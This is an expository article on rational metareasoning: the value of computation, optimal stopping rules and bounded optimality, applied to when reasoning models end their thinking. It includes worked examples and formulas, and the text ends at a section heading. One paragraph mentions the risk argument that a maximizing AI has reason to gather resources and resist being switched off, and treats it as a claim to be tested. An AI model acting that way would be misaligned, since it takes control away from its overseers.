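# Rational metareasoning and the value of computation as a test of learned halting

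## What it means to stop thinking at the right time

Rational metareasoning is the theory of how an agent should allocate its limited time and computing power to thinking. It began in artificial intelligence research, and psychologists later used it to explain how people ration mental effort. Its best-known rule is that an agent should stop thinking when the expected gain from more thought is worth less than the time and computing power it would take. Developers train AI systems that control the length of their own reasoning, and the theory now also provides a standard for judging whether these systems stop when they should.

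*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea of rational metareasoning to 1968, when Matheson noted that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem, open to the same methods as any other. In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search this way. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the theory from 1988 on and tried it on an Othello program.

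A recorded run of Qwen3-4B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows the decision in a modern setting. Qwen3-4B is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace is made of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. In this run, the problem concerned a pie chart, and the correct answer was 107 degrees. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) cut copies of the trace at many points and made the model give a short answer from each. After 1,235 tokens the answer was 107. It later changed to 106, but from 1,573 tokens onward every answer they sampled was 107 again.

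So at token 1,235 the model had reached the right answer and could either give it or go on for, say, another thousand tokens. Stopping there looks best to someone who knows the answer is right, but the model didn't know that, and its answer was still unsteady enough to change. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe what seems a plainer case in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, where a model derived the correct answer to a mathematics problem in 500 tokens and then generated 452 more before it ended its trace. They call the 452 tokens redundant, and for that one trace they were, but it is harder to say whether generating them was a mistake. A check that finds no error may still have been worth making if errors of that kind are common. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) makes the converse point that worthwhile thought can still end in failure,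 because an agent has to judge the value of continuing before it knows the outcome.

### Computations, beliefs and halting policies

In this theory, a computation is an internal step that changes what an agent believes or will choose but does not act on the world. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, contrasts opening a door, an external action, with writing data to a memory location, an internal one. External actions can bring rewards directly, while a computation has value only because it may lead the agent to a better action. Hay and colleagues call the choice of an external action the object-level decision and the choice of what to compute the metalevel decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) phrases these decisions as the questions "what should I do?" and "how should I decide what to do?"

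A chess program that plays a losing move loses the game, whereas one that only simulates the move uses some computation, usually the same amount as for simulating a good move. It can therefore make sense to examine an option that seems poor, if doing so takes little computation and might change the program's current choice.

The simplest version of the theory applies only under a condition stated in *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026): computations affect the result only through the final decision and the resources they use. A language model that works on an algebra problem in its trace meets this condition. A model that can also use tools meets it only in part, because a tool call is an action that might, for example, send an email or delete a file. Each stretch of thinking between such calls may still meet the condition.

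Computation changes an agent's beliefs, which are the probabilities it gives to the possible answers or outcomes at a given moment. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. Suppose an agent gives 107 a probability of 0.8 and 106 a probability of 0.15. If a correct answer is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, answering 107 now has an expected utility of 0.8. If another thousand tokens would on average raise the chance of a correct final answer to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 points. The agent should continue if using those tokens deducts 0.02 points from its score, but answer now if it deducts 0.1.

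In this scheme, becoming surer has value only if it can change the answer. If the agent would answer 107 whatever the next thousand tokens contained, those tokens have zero value, even before accounting for the compute they use. Tuisov notes more generally that information about the best decision can be useless, either because it cannot change that decision or because the options differ too little for a change to matter.

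Language models are harder to analyze because nobody finds a ready-made table of beliefs inside them. Brown and colleagues provide a rough substitute by cutting traces at different points and recording the answer the model would give at each cut. But they generate only one answer per cut, always taking the most likely next token, so the answer alone cannot show whether 107 was much more likely than 106 or only slightly more likely. A switch from 107 to 106 could therefore reflect a substantial change in the model's beliefs or a small shift between two nearly tied answers.

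A policy is a rule that maps an agent's present situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A halting policy determines at each step whether to compute further or to answer. An engineer can write such a rule by hand ("stop after eight passes"), but the policies of interest here are learned in training. In training by reward, the system makes many attempts, a scoring procedure scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can also train a halting policy from labelled examples, as Brown and colleagues did by marking points in finished traces as places to stop or continue. With either method, nobody has to program the system to compare the benefit of further computation with the resources it uses. If the system has learned to make that comparison, an observer has to find it in the system's behaviour.

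### Where trained systems halt

Ordinary neural networks do a fixed amount of work on every input. Some designs instead pass their internal state through the same layer repeatedly, and a small added component determines after each pass whether to make another. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) describes two early examples. Adaptive Computation Time (Graves, 2016) adds a halting unit to a network and trains it with a penalty for computation, called the "ponder cost". PonderNet (Banino and colleagues, 2021) learns a probability of stopping at each step. In both, one computation is one pass through the layer.

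An agent that acts in an environment can also decide, before each action, when to stop thinking. Game programs, for example, explore possible sequences of moves and must at some point stop and play. Salla and Stepputtis built a learned version for tasks such as robot control. Their agent takes in the current state, refines its internal representation of that state up to eight times, and then sends one action to the environment. After each refinement before the eighth, a part of the network called the halting head outputs a probability of stopping. During training, the agent stops at random with that probability. In testing, it acts as soon as the probability exceeds one half. The representation is a list of numbers, which an observer cannot read as a plan the way one can read a game program's sequences of moves. Stopping also has longer-lasting consequences here than in a quiz, because when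 the agent stops affects which action it takes, and that action affects every situation that follows.

Language models halt when they end their reasoning traces. Qwen3-4B does this by generating a closing tag, a token it can generate at any step, and then begins its final answer. Its halting policy is the probability of the closing tag at each point in the trace, given the question and everything generated so far.

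What counts as one computation in a trace is less obvious. A single token is the smallest candidate, but few tokens express a thought on their own. Brown and colleagues looked for stopping points at paragraph breaks and before phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Huang and colleagues split responses into steps at line breaks. The choice affects what an analysis can find, because an analysis that uses coarse steps can miss a good stopping point in the middle of one.

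In commercial use, the choice of when to stop thinking affects cost. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and OpenAI bills them at the output rate. According to Anthropic's corresponding guide, *Steering thinking*, Claude models determine for each request whether to reason and how much, so the policy includes halting before the first step. A setting called effort makes the model more or less likely to think, but Anthropic describes it as soft guidance that doesn't guarantee a token count.

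Both companies also let developers set a hard limit on the total number of tokens. When a trace reaches this limit, generation stops immediately, and OpenAI warns that the customer may pay for the reasoning and receive no visible answer. The limit causes this stop, not the halting policy, so anyone measuring the policy has to separate these traces from the rest. Otherwise, a model that would have continued for twice as long will appear to have stopped on its own.

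### The rule as a standard

The rule to be tested is that an agent should keep computing only while the expected improvement in its final decision, counting any later computations that the next one makes worthwhile, exceeds the cost of obtaining it. The value of computation is that expected improvement minus that cost. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) puts the stopping condition in these terms: an agent should stop thinking and act when no available computation has positive value.

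The rule can serve as a standard because it identifies the best use of thought for an agent with given beliefs, given computations and a given penalty for computing. If a trained policy stops at a different point than the rule would, we can in principle calculate the value lost. The policy need not solve the rule's equations itself. Tuisov states that they describe an ideal and that solving them is generally as hard as the original search problem. A network could still come close to the rule through habits learned in training, much as a good chess player manages a clock without solving such equations. A network may also contain estimates of the value of continuing and not use them to decide when to stop. The agent of Salla and Stepputtis has components that predict value after every refinement, but its halting head does not receive their outputs.

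*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes judging by this standard as assessing how well an agent trades the quality of its decisions against the resources it uses to deliberate. This differs from counting correct answers. If one model gets one more question right in every hundred than another but uses twice as many tokens, which has the better halting policy depends on what a token costs and what a correct answer is worth, and the model contains neither value.

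The same dependence makes it easy to misjudge a quick stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* notes that a person and a model could expect the same gain in accuracy from another step and still value that gain differently. If someone abandons a puzzle after thirty seconds, the stopping time alone doesn't show whether they are bad at judging puzzles or judge them well and have better things to do.

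### Two questions

Most of what follows concerns whether learned halting policies come close to the standard. No trained system will match it exactly, so the size of the errors matters, and so does whether they follow a pattern. A policy might stop a little early on some questions and a little late on others, with no pattern, or it might think too long about every easy question and stop too soon on hard ones. The average loss could be the same in both cases, but a regular pattern of errors suggests that the system follows some other rule, which an observer might be able to identify and use to predict what it does next.

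The other question is whether a predictable departure from the best halting rule counts against describing a system as a maximizer. A maximizer is an agent whose choices have the highest expected value by some fixed measure. The measure has to be fixed because, if an observer could choose it after seeing the behaviour, almost any behaviour would fit the description.

The usual contrast is with a satisficer, an agent that takes the first option that reaches a set threshold, called its aspiration level. Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice", to describe decision makers who cannot work out the best option and settle for one that is good enough. A satisficing model might stop reasoning whenever its confidence in an answer reaches 90 percent, regardless of how important the question is or how much tokens cost.

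Observing such a model once would not show whether it is a maximizer or a satisficer, because the best rule can also look like a threshold. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent can test an uncertain option by repeated simulation before it chooses. If the penalty for each simulation is low enough, the best policy is to keep simulating until either successes or failures lead by two. From outside, that resembles an aspiration level. The difference should appear when the penalty for computation or the value of the decision changes, because a maximizer that accounts for them will adjust its threshold, while a satisficer with a set level will not.

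Several well-known arguments about risk from advanced AI depend on the assumption that the AI is a strong maximizer. An agent that maximizes its goal has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, whatever the goal is, while an agent that settles for enough may have much less reason to do either. If trained systems systematically depart from maximizing, even in a choice as small as when to stop thinking, people who make these arguments need to show why the assumption would hold for larger choices.

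## Stating the stopping decision as a decision problem

To judge a trained system against the best halting rule, we need an exact statement of the problem that rule solves. The statement must specify what the agent can do at each moment, what it believes, and what it gains or loses by continuing. Researchers developed it over about thirty years, starting from the question of how much it is worth to find something out before making a decision.

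### From the value of information to the value of computation

Ronald Howard, a decision analyst, answered that question in 1966. In his information value theory, an observation is worth the average improvement it brings to the decision that follows. A company that might drill for oil can use this to decide whether to pay for a survey first. If it would drill regardless of the survey's result, the survey is worth nothing.

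Hay and colleagues recount that Matheson applied Howard's idea to computation in 1968. Unlike a survey, a computation brings in no outside facts and only works out what follows from information the agent already has. In the pie-chart problem, for example, the answer was 107 degrees before Qwen3-4B generated any tokens. But an agent with limited computing power doesn't know what its next computation will produce, so it can assign probabilities to the possible results, just as the oil company does for its survey. Tuisov states explicitly that these probabilities describe the agent's own uncertainty and that the problem itself may involve no chance.

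I. J. Good's chess proposal of the same year applied the idea to game search, and Good also supplied a standard for the agent as a whole. He distinguished Type I rationality, which means following the axioms of decision theory regardless of the time and other resources that reasoning uses, from Type II rationality, which takes those resources into account. A chess player who finds the best move but loses on time may be rational in the Type I sense but not the Type II sense. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces the distinction to a paper Good published in 1952, whereas Hay and colleagues date the term "Type II rationality" to after the chess proposal.

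Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, turned the idea into a working program in the late 1980s. His *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990) separates the value of a computation's current result from the loss caused by the computing done so far. Horvitz's "expected value of computation" is the same quantity as the value of computation.

His program, Protos, advised on decisions in intensive care. In an example from Horvitz and colleagues, a 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, delay may lead to cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, a ventilator she doesn't need may keep her in hospital for a long time and expose her to pneumonia. It is better to put her on a ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. Calculating that probability exactly from a network of 37 linked medical variables could take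 too long, so their method calculated an upper and a lower bound and narrowed the gap between them. On the computer they used, the gap halved about every 36 seconds in a typical run. Knowing this rate, a program can estimate how likely more calculation is to change the decision, and weigh that against the harm of waiting.

In one of Horvitz's runs, Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended an action. When he made the same case less urgent, it continued for 42 seconds, by which time both bounds on the probability lay on the same side of the threshold. The exact probability was still unknown, but further calculation could not have changed the recommendation. Horvitz used sample values for the utilities, so these runs demonstrate how the rule responds to urgency but are not evidence that it benefits patients.

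A rule for stopping early is useful only if the algorithm has a usable answer when it stops. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy studied such algorithms in 1988 and named them anytime algorithms. They return an answer whenever they are interrupted, and the answer tends to improve with time. Horvitz called a similar property flexibility and worked out why it helps when a deadline is uncertain. Suppose a program needs a full minute to produce any answer. If it could also produce a rough answer after thirty seconds, its expected utility would rise by the value of that rough answer multiplied by the chance that the deadline falls in the second half of the minute.

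Horvitz also warns that a flexible program may take longer to reach its final result, and that some strategies produce results that get worse before they get better. Reasoning models only loosely fit the description of an anytime algorithm. Brown and colleagues could cut Qwen3-4B's trace anywhere and get an answer, but the answer went from right to wrong and back.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* gave the theory the form that later work builds on. Liu (1999) summarizes their starting point in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*. At any moment the agent has a default action, the one it would take if it stopped now. The value of a computation is the utility of acting after it minus the utility of taking the default action now. If the utility lost by thinking depends only on how long the thinking takes, and not on which action the agent ends up choosing, this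 value equals the benefit of the computation minus the loss from delay. The ideal agent keeps performing the computation with the highest value until every available computation has a negative value, then takes its current default action.

### The value of one computation

Suppose an agent has to choose among several options, which may be moves in a game or possible answers to a question. Let $s$ stand for everything its computations have revealed so far, and $\mu_i(s)$ for the utility it expects from option $i$ given $s$. If it stops now, it takes the option that looks best, and expects

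$$m(s) = \max_i \mu_i(s).$$

A further computation $x$ costs $c$ and takes the agent to a new state $s'$, which depends on the result. The myopic value of computation (VOC), worked out as if the agent had to stop right after $x$, is

$$\text{VOC}_{\text{myopic}}(x \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[m(s')] - m(s) - c.$$

The first term is the value the agent expects if it computes once more and then chooses. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages the value of the best option after each possible result of $x$, weighted by the probability the agent now gives that result. The best option is taken separately for each result because the agent sees the result before it chooses. All the value of a computation comes from being able to pick a different option depending on the result. The second term is the value of the default action, which the agent could take immediately, and the third is the cost, in the same units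 as the utility of the decision. Leaving out the cost gives the gross value.

The formula implies that a computation has zero gross value if it cannot change the agent's choice. Suppose option 1 looks best now and would still look best after every possible result of $x$. Then $\mathbb{E}[m(s')]$ is the average of the agent's future estimates of option 1. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, this average equals its present estimate, because an agent that expected the estimate to rise should already have raised it. The two terms cancel, so the VOC is $-c$.

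Tuisov proves by a similar argument that the gross myopic value is never negative. If the agent ignored the result and took option 1 anyway, it would get on average exactly what it gets by stopping now. Taking whichever option looks best after each result yields at least as much on average. The agent therefore never expects thinking to make its decision worse, though thinking can still waste time.

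The proof assumes that an agent updates correctly and can ignore what it has learned, but a trained network may be unable to do either. Each token in a reasoning trace can influence every later token, so a language model cannot simply ignore some of them, and training does not guarantee that it weighs them correctly. A model that has reached the right answer might generate a plausible but mistaken objection and switch to a wrong answer. This can happen often enough that longer reasoning lowers its accuracy.

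A single switch, like the one from 107 to 106 in the Qwen3-4B run, doesn't establish that. An agent that updates perfectly will also sometimes abandon a right answer because it came across misleading evidence. And if someone examines only traces that had already reached the right answer, the first change of answer in each will always be for the worse. The theorem is about averages, so strong evidence would be a fall in average accuracy after another five hundred tokens, on questions the experimenter selected without regard to whether the early answer was right.

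For a network, then, it is safer to base the formula on its actual answers, replacing $m(s')$ with the utility of the answer it would give after $x$ and $m(s)$ with the utility of the answer it would give now. The average utility after $x$ can be lower than the average utility now, in which case stopping is better than performing $x$ and then answering, even with no penalty for tokens. A halting policy that seems to stop too early may therefore be compensating for a model that makes poor use of long traces.

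### The metalevel decision problem

The myopic formula covers one computation followed by a stop. Hay and colleagues cover the whole process by describing the metalevel decision problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty. This model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, and the reward for each move. The table compares their definition with its closest equivalent in a reasoning model.

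| Part of the problem | General definition | In a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The results of all computations so far, or a final state once the agent has stopped | The question and the trace so far |
| Computations | Those available in the current state, each with a probability for every possible result | Generating another token or another step |
| Stop action | The agent ends the process and takes the option that looks best | The closing tag, and then the answer |
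| Cost | A fixed amount $c > 0$ for each computation | The price of the tokens |
| Reward on stopping | $m(s)$, the expected utility of the best option | The probability that the answer is correct, if a correct answer is worth one point |

The reward for stopping is an expected utility, so it doesn't depend on whether the answer turns out to be correct. A policy's total value is the average of this reward minus $c$ for each computation performed.

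Tuisov's version lets the cost of a computation, and the set of available computations, depend on what the agent has already done. This suits language models, where a late token usually takes slightly more computing than an early one because it draws on a longer text. Tuisov also points out that the complete record of computations and results can always serve as the state, even when no shorter summary of the agent's beliefs exists. An observer can therefore apply the framework to a trace without first finding an explicit representation of beliefs inside the network, although estimating the probabilities remains a separate problem.

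Let $V(s)$ be the value of being in state $s$ and making the best choices from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s) = \max\left\{\, m(s),\;\; \max_x \big(\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - c\big) \right\}.$$

The agent compares the value of stopping now, $m(s)$, with the value of the best computation it could do next. The value of computing contains $V$ again, because after seeing the result the agent will face the same choice in the new state. If the number of computations and their possible results are finite, one can solve the equation backwards from the last possible step, where the agent has to stop and its value is therefore known. This gives the values one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Tuisov writes the equation with losses instead of utilities and proves that the solution is an optimal policy in this finite case.

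The dynamic VOC follows from the myopic formula by a single substitution, $V(s')$ for $m(s')$:

$$\text{VOC}_{\text{dynamic}}(x \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - m(s) - c.$$

The exact stopping condition is that the agent should stop when, and only when, the dynamic VOC of every available computation is zero or less. (At exactly zero it makes no difference, and the convention is to stop.)

Since the agent can always stop at $s'$, $V(s')$ is never smaller than $m(s')$, so the dynamic VOC is never smaller than the myopic one. A positive myopic VOC is therefore enough reason to continue, but continuing can still be worthwhile when the myopic VOC is negative. Suppose a model has an answer and could check it by a second method that takes twenty steps. No result of the first step alone could change the answer, so that step's myopic VOC is $-c$, but the finished check might well change it. Hay and colleagues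 note that for this reason the myopic rule tends to stop too early.

They also show that the best policy's expected number of further computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$, where the value of perfect information is what the agent would gain from learning the utility of every option at once. For an agent that is 80 percent sure of an answer worth one point, perfect information is worth 0.2 points. If each step deducts 0.01 points, the best policy takes at most twenty more steps on average. In some problems, however, there is no limit on the length of a single run, because favourable and unfavourable results can keep cancelling each other out. One very long trace is therefore weak evidence of a bad halting policy, much weaker than a high average length.

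When computations differ in cost, Tuisov argues for subtracting each one's cost from its value, and warns that ranking them by value per unit of cost is not optimal in general.

### Why simulations are not bandit pulls

Go programs popularized a different way of choosing computations. Before each move, such a program simulates many random continuations of the game, and it needs a rule for choosing which move to simulate next. UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári published in 2006 and which formed the core of the Go program MoGo, takes its rule from the theory of bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. Each pull gives the gambler information and also wins or loses money.

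Hay and colleagues argue that bandit rules solve a different problem from choosing which moves to simulate, because a simulated move wins and loses nothing. Pulling a poor slot machine loses money, so bandit rules avoid options with a poor record, even when simulating one could change the current choice. They also include no decision about when to stop, because they assume that the pulls go on forever.

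Gittins proved that, under certain conditions, a bandit player does best by always pulling the machine with the highest score, where each machine's score is calculated from its own record alone. Hay and colleagues give a counterexample to the equivalent claim for computations. Option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. Option 3 has a known value. Examining option 1 or option 2 reveals its value exactly and subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. If option 3 is worth 0, solving the Bellman equation gives a dynamic VOC of 0.05 for examining option 1 and 0.0125 for examining option 2. If option 3 is worth 1, the values are 0.1375 and 0.2, so it is better to examine option 2 first.

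Options 1 and 2 are the same in both cases. If examining option 2 reveals its lower value, 0.25, the agent can switch to option 3 when that fallback is worth 1, but has no reason to when it is worth 0. In the second case, the myopic VOC of examining option 2 is −0.2, and its dynamic VOC is positive only because the agent would go on to examine option 1 if option 2 had the lower value. So the value of another computation depends on the alternatives to the leading answer as well as on how uncertain that answer is. A halting policy based only on confidence in the leading answer does not account for those alternatives.

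### Information gain and the value of a decision

The VOC is hard to compute, so designers often use information gain instead. Information gain measures how much the agent would learn, as the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all answers are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Tuisov works out when information gain matches the VOC.

Information gain equals the gross myopic VOC under logarithmic loss, where the agent reports a probability for every possible answer and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. The agent's best report is what it believes, and the loss it expects from that report equals the entropy of its beliefs. A computation therefore reduces the expected loss by as much as it reduces the expected entropy. Information gain would be the right measure for a weather forecaster whose employer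 scored the forecasts this way.

If the agent gives one answer and only its correctness counts, the gross value of a computation is the expected increase in the highest probability assigned to any answer. If no possible result of the computation would change which answer is most probable, its gross value is zero, even if it reduces the entropy over answers substantially.

Information gain can also rank computations badly when some errors matter more than others. Tuisov demonstrates this with an agent that must report two facts but has time to look up only one. The first is the result of a fair coin toss, and getting it wrong loses 0.01 points. The second is true with a probability of 0.1, and getting it wrong loses a full point. Looking up the coin toss yields one bit of information, while looking up the second fact yields about 0.47 bits. An agent that maximizes information gain therefore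 looks up the coin toss and saves an average of 0.005 points, when looking up the second fact would have saved 0.1. Lowering the penalty for the coin toss further can make the ratio of the first saving to the second arbitrarily small.

In the other direction Tuisov does find a guarantee. If a computation is expected to yield little information about the correct answer, its gross myopic value must be small too. The bound is

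$$\text{gross myopic value} \;\le\; L_{\max}\sqrt{I/2},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss and $I$ is the information gain in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It applies when the loss depends only on the quantity that the information is about. If a wrong answer loses one point and a step yields 0.02 nats, the step's gross myopic value is at most 0.1 points.

This bound gives some support to stopping when an agent no longer expects its confidence to change, but only if the agent evaluates computations one at a time. The first step of a long check may yield almost no information and still be worth taking. A trained network can also violate the bound's assumptions, since the proof relies on the same correct updating as before.

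### The best program for a machine

Working out the VOC also takes computation. Horvitz accounts for this in his formula by subtracting the time spent on metareasoning from the time available for the problem. But deciding whether the metareasoning is worth the time would itself take time, and so on without end. His practical answer is to keep the control calculation fast or to do it in advance. In the second case, an engineer analyzes a whole class of problems and gives the program simple rules to follow when it runs.

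In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made the choice of program the centre of the theory. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program solves the optimization problem that its machine and its task environment set. If $M$ is the machine and $E$ the environment, the bounded-optimal program is

$$\ell_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E),$$

where $L_M$ is the set of programs that can run on $M$ and $V$ is the expected utility that a program achieves when it runs there. Horvitz had already used the term "bounded optimality" for a similar idea.

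The VOC rule is applied to each computation according to its value at that moment, whereas bounded optimality is a property of the whole program, judged by its average result. That result already reflects any time the program spends deciding when to stop. This ends the regress, because a designer or training procedure does the optimizing before the agent starts work. A program that always stops after eight passes could be bounded-optimal, even though it stops too soon on some inputs and too late on others, if every more selective rule would take more time than it saved. A program that calculated the exact VOC before every step could do very badly on the same machine.

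Finding the best program is usually hard as well. Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of designs and define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* also begins to examine how an agent could learn a bounded-optimal configuration from experience, which is the part closest to modern training. Each setting of a network's parameters is a program the network can run, and training searches for a setting that scores well. Training isn't guaranteed to find the best program, and the training score may not match the utility that an observer has in mind.

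A trained halting policy can therefore fall short of the exact stopping condition because of the machine's limits or because of a failure in training. No program limited to the same computations can exceed the value of the optimal metalevel policy, since the computation needed to make that policy's control decisions isn't counted. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable for any program on that machine. Only the part that another program on the same machine could recover counts as a failure of training. Nobody can calculate that part exactly for a large network, but an experiment can establish a minimum. If adding a simple stopping rule, such as one trained on marked points in finished traces, achieves a higher net value than the model's own halting policy, even after counting the rule's own computation, then the model's avoidable loss is at least the difference between the two.

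## Computing the best stopping rule

In a small enough problem, we can compute the best stopping rule exactly and see where simpler rules differ from it. Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A always gives a utility of 0.5. Option B gives a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the agent initially considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent can simulate option B as often as it likes before choosing. Each simulation succeeds at the same unknown rate as option B and subtracts 0.01 from the agent's total utility. Hay and colleagues use this problem, without fixing the amount subtracted per simulation, to prove one of their main results about stopping.

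After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the agent's estimate of the success rate is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. It is 1/2 before any simulation, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. Because a success has utility 1, this estimate is also the expected utility of choosing option B.

### One simulation at a time

At the start, both options are worth 0.5, and the first simulation is equally likely to succeed or fail. After a success the agent would choose option B, now worth 2/3, and after a failure it would choose option A, still worth 1/2. The average is 7/12, so the simulation is worth 1/12 (about 0.083) before cost. Its myopic VOC is about 0.073, so the agent should run it.

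Suppose it succeeds. The next simulation will succeed with probability 2/3, which would raise the estimate for option B to 3/4, and fail with probability 1/3, which would bring it back to 1/2. The agent can expect

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

exactly what option B is worth already. Even a failure would only make the two options equal, so no result of this simulation gives the agent a reason to switch. The value before cost is zero, the myopic VOC is −0.01, and the myopic rule stops.

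Stopping here is a small mistake. If the second simulation fails, the options are tied, and a third simulation is then worth running. A success would raise option B to 3/5, and a failure would leave the agent with option A at 1/2, for an average of 0.55. That is 0.05 more than either option is worth at the tie. The tie occurs with probability 1/3, so the plan "simulate again, and once more if that one fails" gains 1/60, or about 0.0167, before cost. The plan always uses one simulation and uses another with probability 1/3, so its expected cost is 0.0133. The net gain is about 0.0033.

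### Working backwards

To find the optimal rule, the agent has to consider longer plans. Backward induction does this by solving the Bellman equation from the last possible step, but the problem has no fixed last step because the number of simulations is unlimited. Hay and colleagues supply one by proving that if the myopic rule would stop in a given state and in every state that further computation could lead to, the optimal rule stops there too.

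After $n$ simulations, the value of one more is at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/(n+3)$ before subtracting $c$, the utility lost per simulation. Here $\lambda$ is the certain payoff of option A. This bound falls as $n$ grows because each new result moves the estimate less than the one before. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $c = 0.01$, the bound equals $c$ at $n = 22$. The myopic rule stops from then on, whatever the results, so by the theorem the optimal rule never runs more than 22 simulations. For any $c$, the cap is $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c - 3$. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent should stop after a single success, because a failure on the next simulation could produce a tie, where the myopic rule would simulate again.

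With at most 22 simulations, there are 276 possible combinations of successes and failures, and one can solve the equation for each, starting with those that have the most simulations. If $c$ is a tenth as large, the cap rises to 247 simulations and the number of combinations to about 31,000, in line with Hay and colleagues' result that the work grows with the square of $1/c$.

The table gives the combinations that determine the rule. Both values include future costs but not the cost of simulations the agent has already run.

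| Successes–failures | Value of stopping | Value of simulating again | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.5714 | 0.5690 | Stop |
| 2–2 | 0.5000 | 0.5257 | Simulate |
| 3–1 | 0.6667 | 0.6567 | Stop |
| 2–1 | 0.6000 | 0.6003 | Simulate |
| 1–1 | 0.5000 | 0.5403 | Simulate |
| 2–0 | 0.7500 | 0.7401 | Stop |
| 1–0 | 0.6667 | 0.6701 | Simulate |
| 0–0 | 0.5000 | 0.5768 | Simulate |

When failures are ahead, the agent would choose option A if it stopped, and the gain from another simulation is the same as when successes lead by the same number. The optimal rule is therefore to stop as soon as successes or failures lead by two, or after five simulations at the latest. This rule uses 2.8 simulations on average.

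The optimal rule has a net value of 0.5768, against 0.5733 for the myopic rule and 0.5 for choosing without any simulation. The myopic rule therefore obtains about 96 percent of the possible benefit at this penalty per simulation. Its share is smaller when the penalty is lower. After the first result, one more simulation has a value of exactly zero before the penalty, so the myopic rule stops after one simulation at any penalty below 1/12. At a penalty of 0.001 it nets 0.582, while a crude rule of always running nine simulations nets 0.605. An observer who varied the penalty within this range would see no change in how long a myopic agent thinks, and might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the penalty.

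### How long the best rule can run

Since a positive myopic VOC always justifies continuing, the myopic rule can stop too early but never too late. In the example, both rules continue at the start and at a tie, but only the optimal rule continues after one success.

Hay and colleagues' limit on the average number of computations is the value of perfect information divided by the utility deducted for each computation. The limit holds because the optimal rule does at least as well as stopping immediately, so the average utility deducted for its simulations can't exceed their average benefit, which can't exceed the value of perfect information. If the agent could learn the true success rate, it would choose option B whenever the rate was above 1/2, for an average utility of 0.625. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.125, and the optimal rule can run at most 12.5 simulations on average.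 Hay and colleagues instead define the utility of option B as the outcome of an actual attempt. Knowing that outcome in advance would be worth 0.25, which gives a looser limit of 25.

The true average is 2.8 simulations, far below this limit, and the longest run is five, far below the cap of 22. Both limits are easy to compute but too loose to show that a policy stops at the right time. A policy that averaged ten simulations would satisfy both and still waste most of its computation.

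Some problems have no cap. Hay and colleagues show this with an example modelled on a statistical test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, now called the sequential probability ratio test. In Wald's test, an experimenter compares two hypotheses by collecting observations one at a time, and stops when the odds between them have moved far enough in either direction. In the example, the agent knows that option B's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, and considers both equally likely. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each failure halves them. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures the odds are $2^{s-f}$, so they depend only on the difference between the two counts. If the counts are tied after a hundred simulations, the odds are even, as they were at the start.

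For example, if each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.005, the best rule is to simulate until successes or failures lead by two. From a tie, two more simulations produce another tie with probability $2 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac49$. (Hay and colleagues give this as 1/3, but the correction doesn't affect their argument.) The chance that the agent is still simulating after 20 simulations is $(4/9)^{10}$, or about 3 in 10,000, and it keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The agent will eventually stop with probability one, since a policy with an infinite average number of computations would have an infinitely negative value.

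The two problems differ only in what the agent believes at the start. When every rate is possible, a long run of evenly balanced results suggests that the rate is close to 1/2, so choosing wrongly would lose very little and the agent may as well stop. When the rate can only be 1/3 or 2/3, one option is clearly better even if the results are balanced, and the agent still doesn't know which. Whether thinking for a long time was a mistake therefore depends on whether the lack of progress was evidence that the choice hardly mattered.

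### When gains don't diminish

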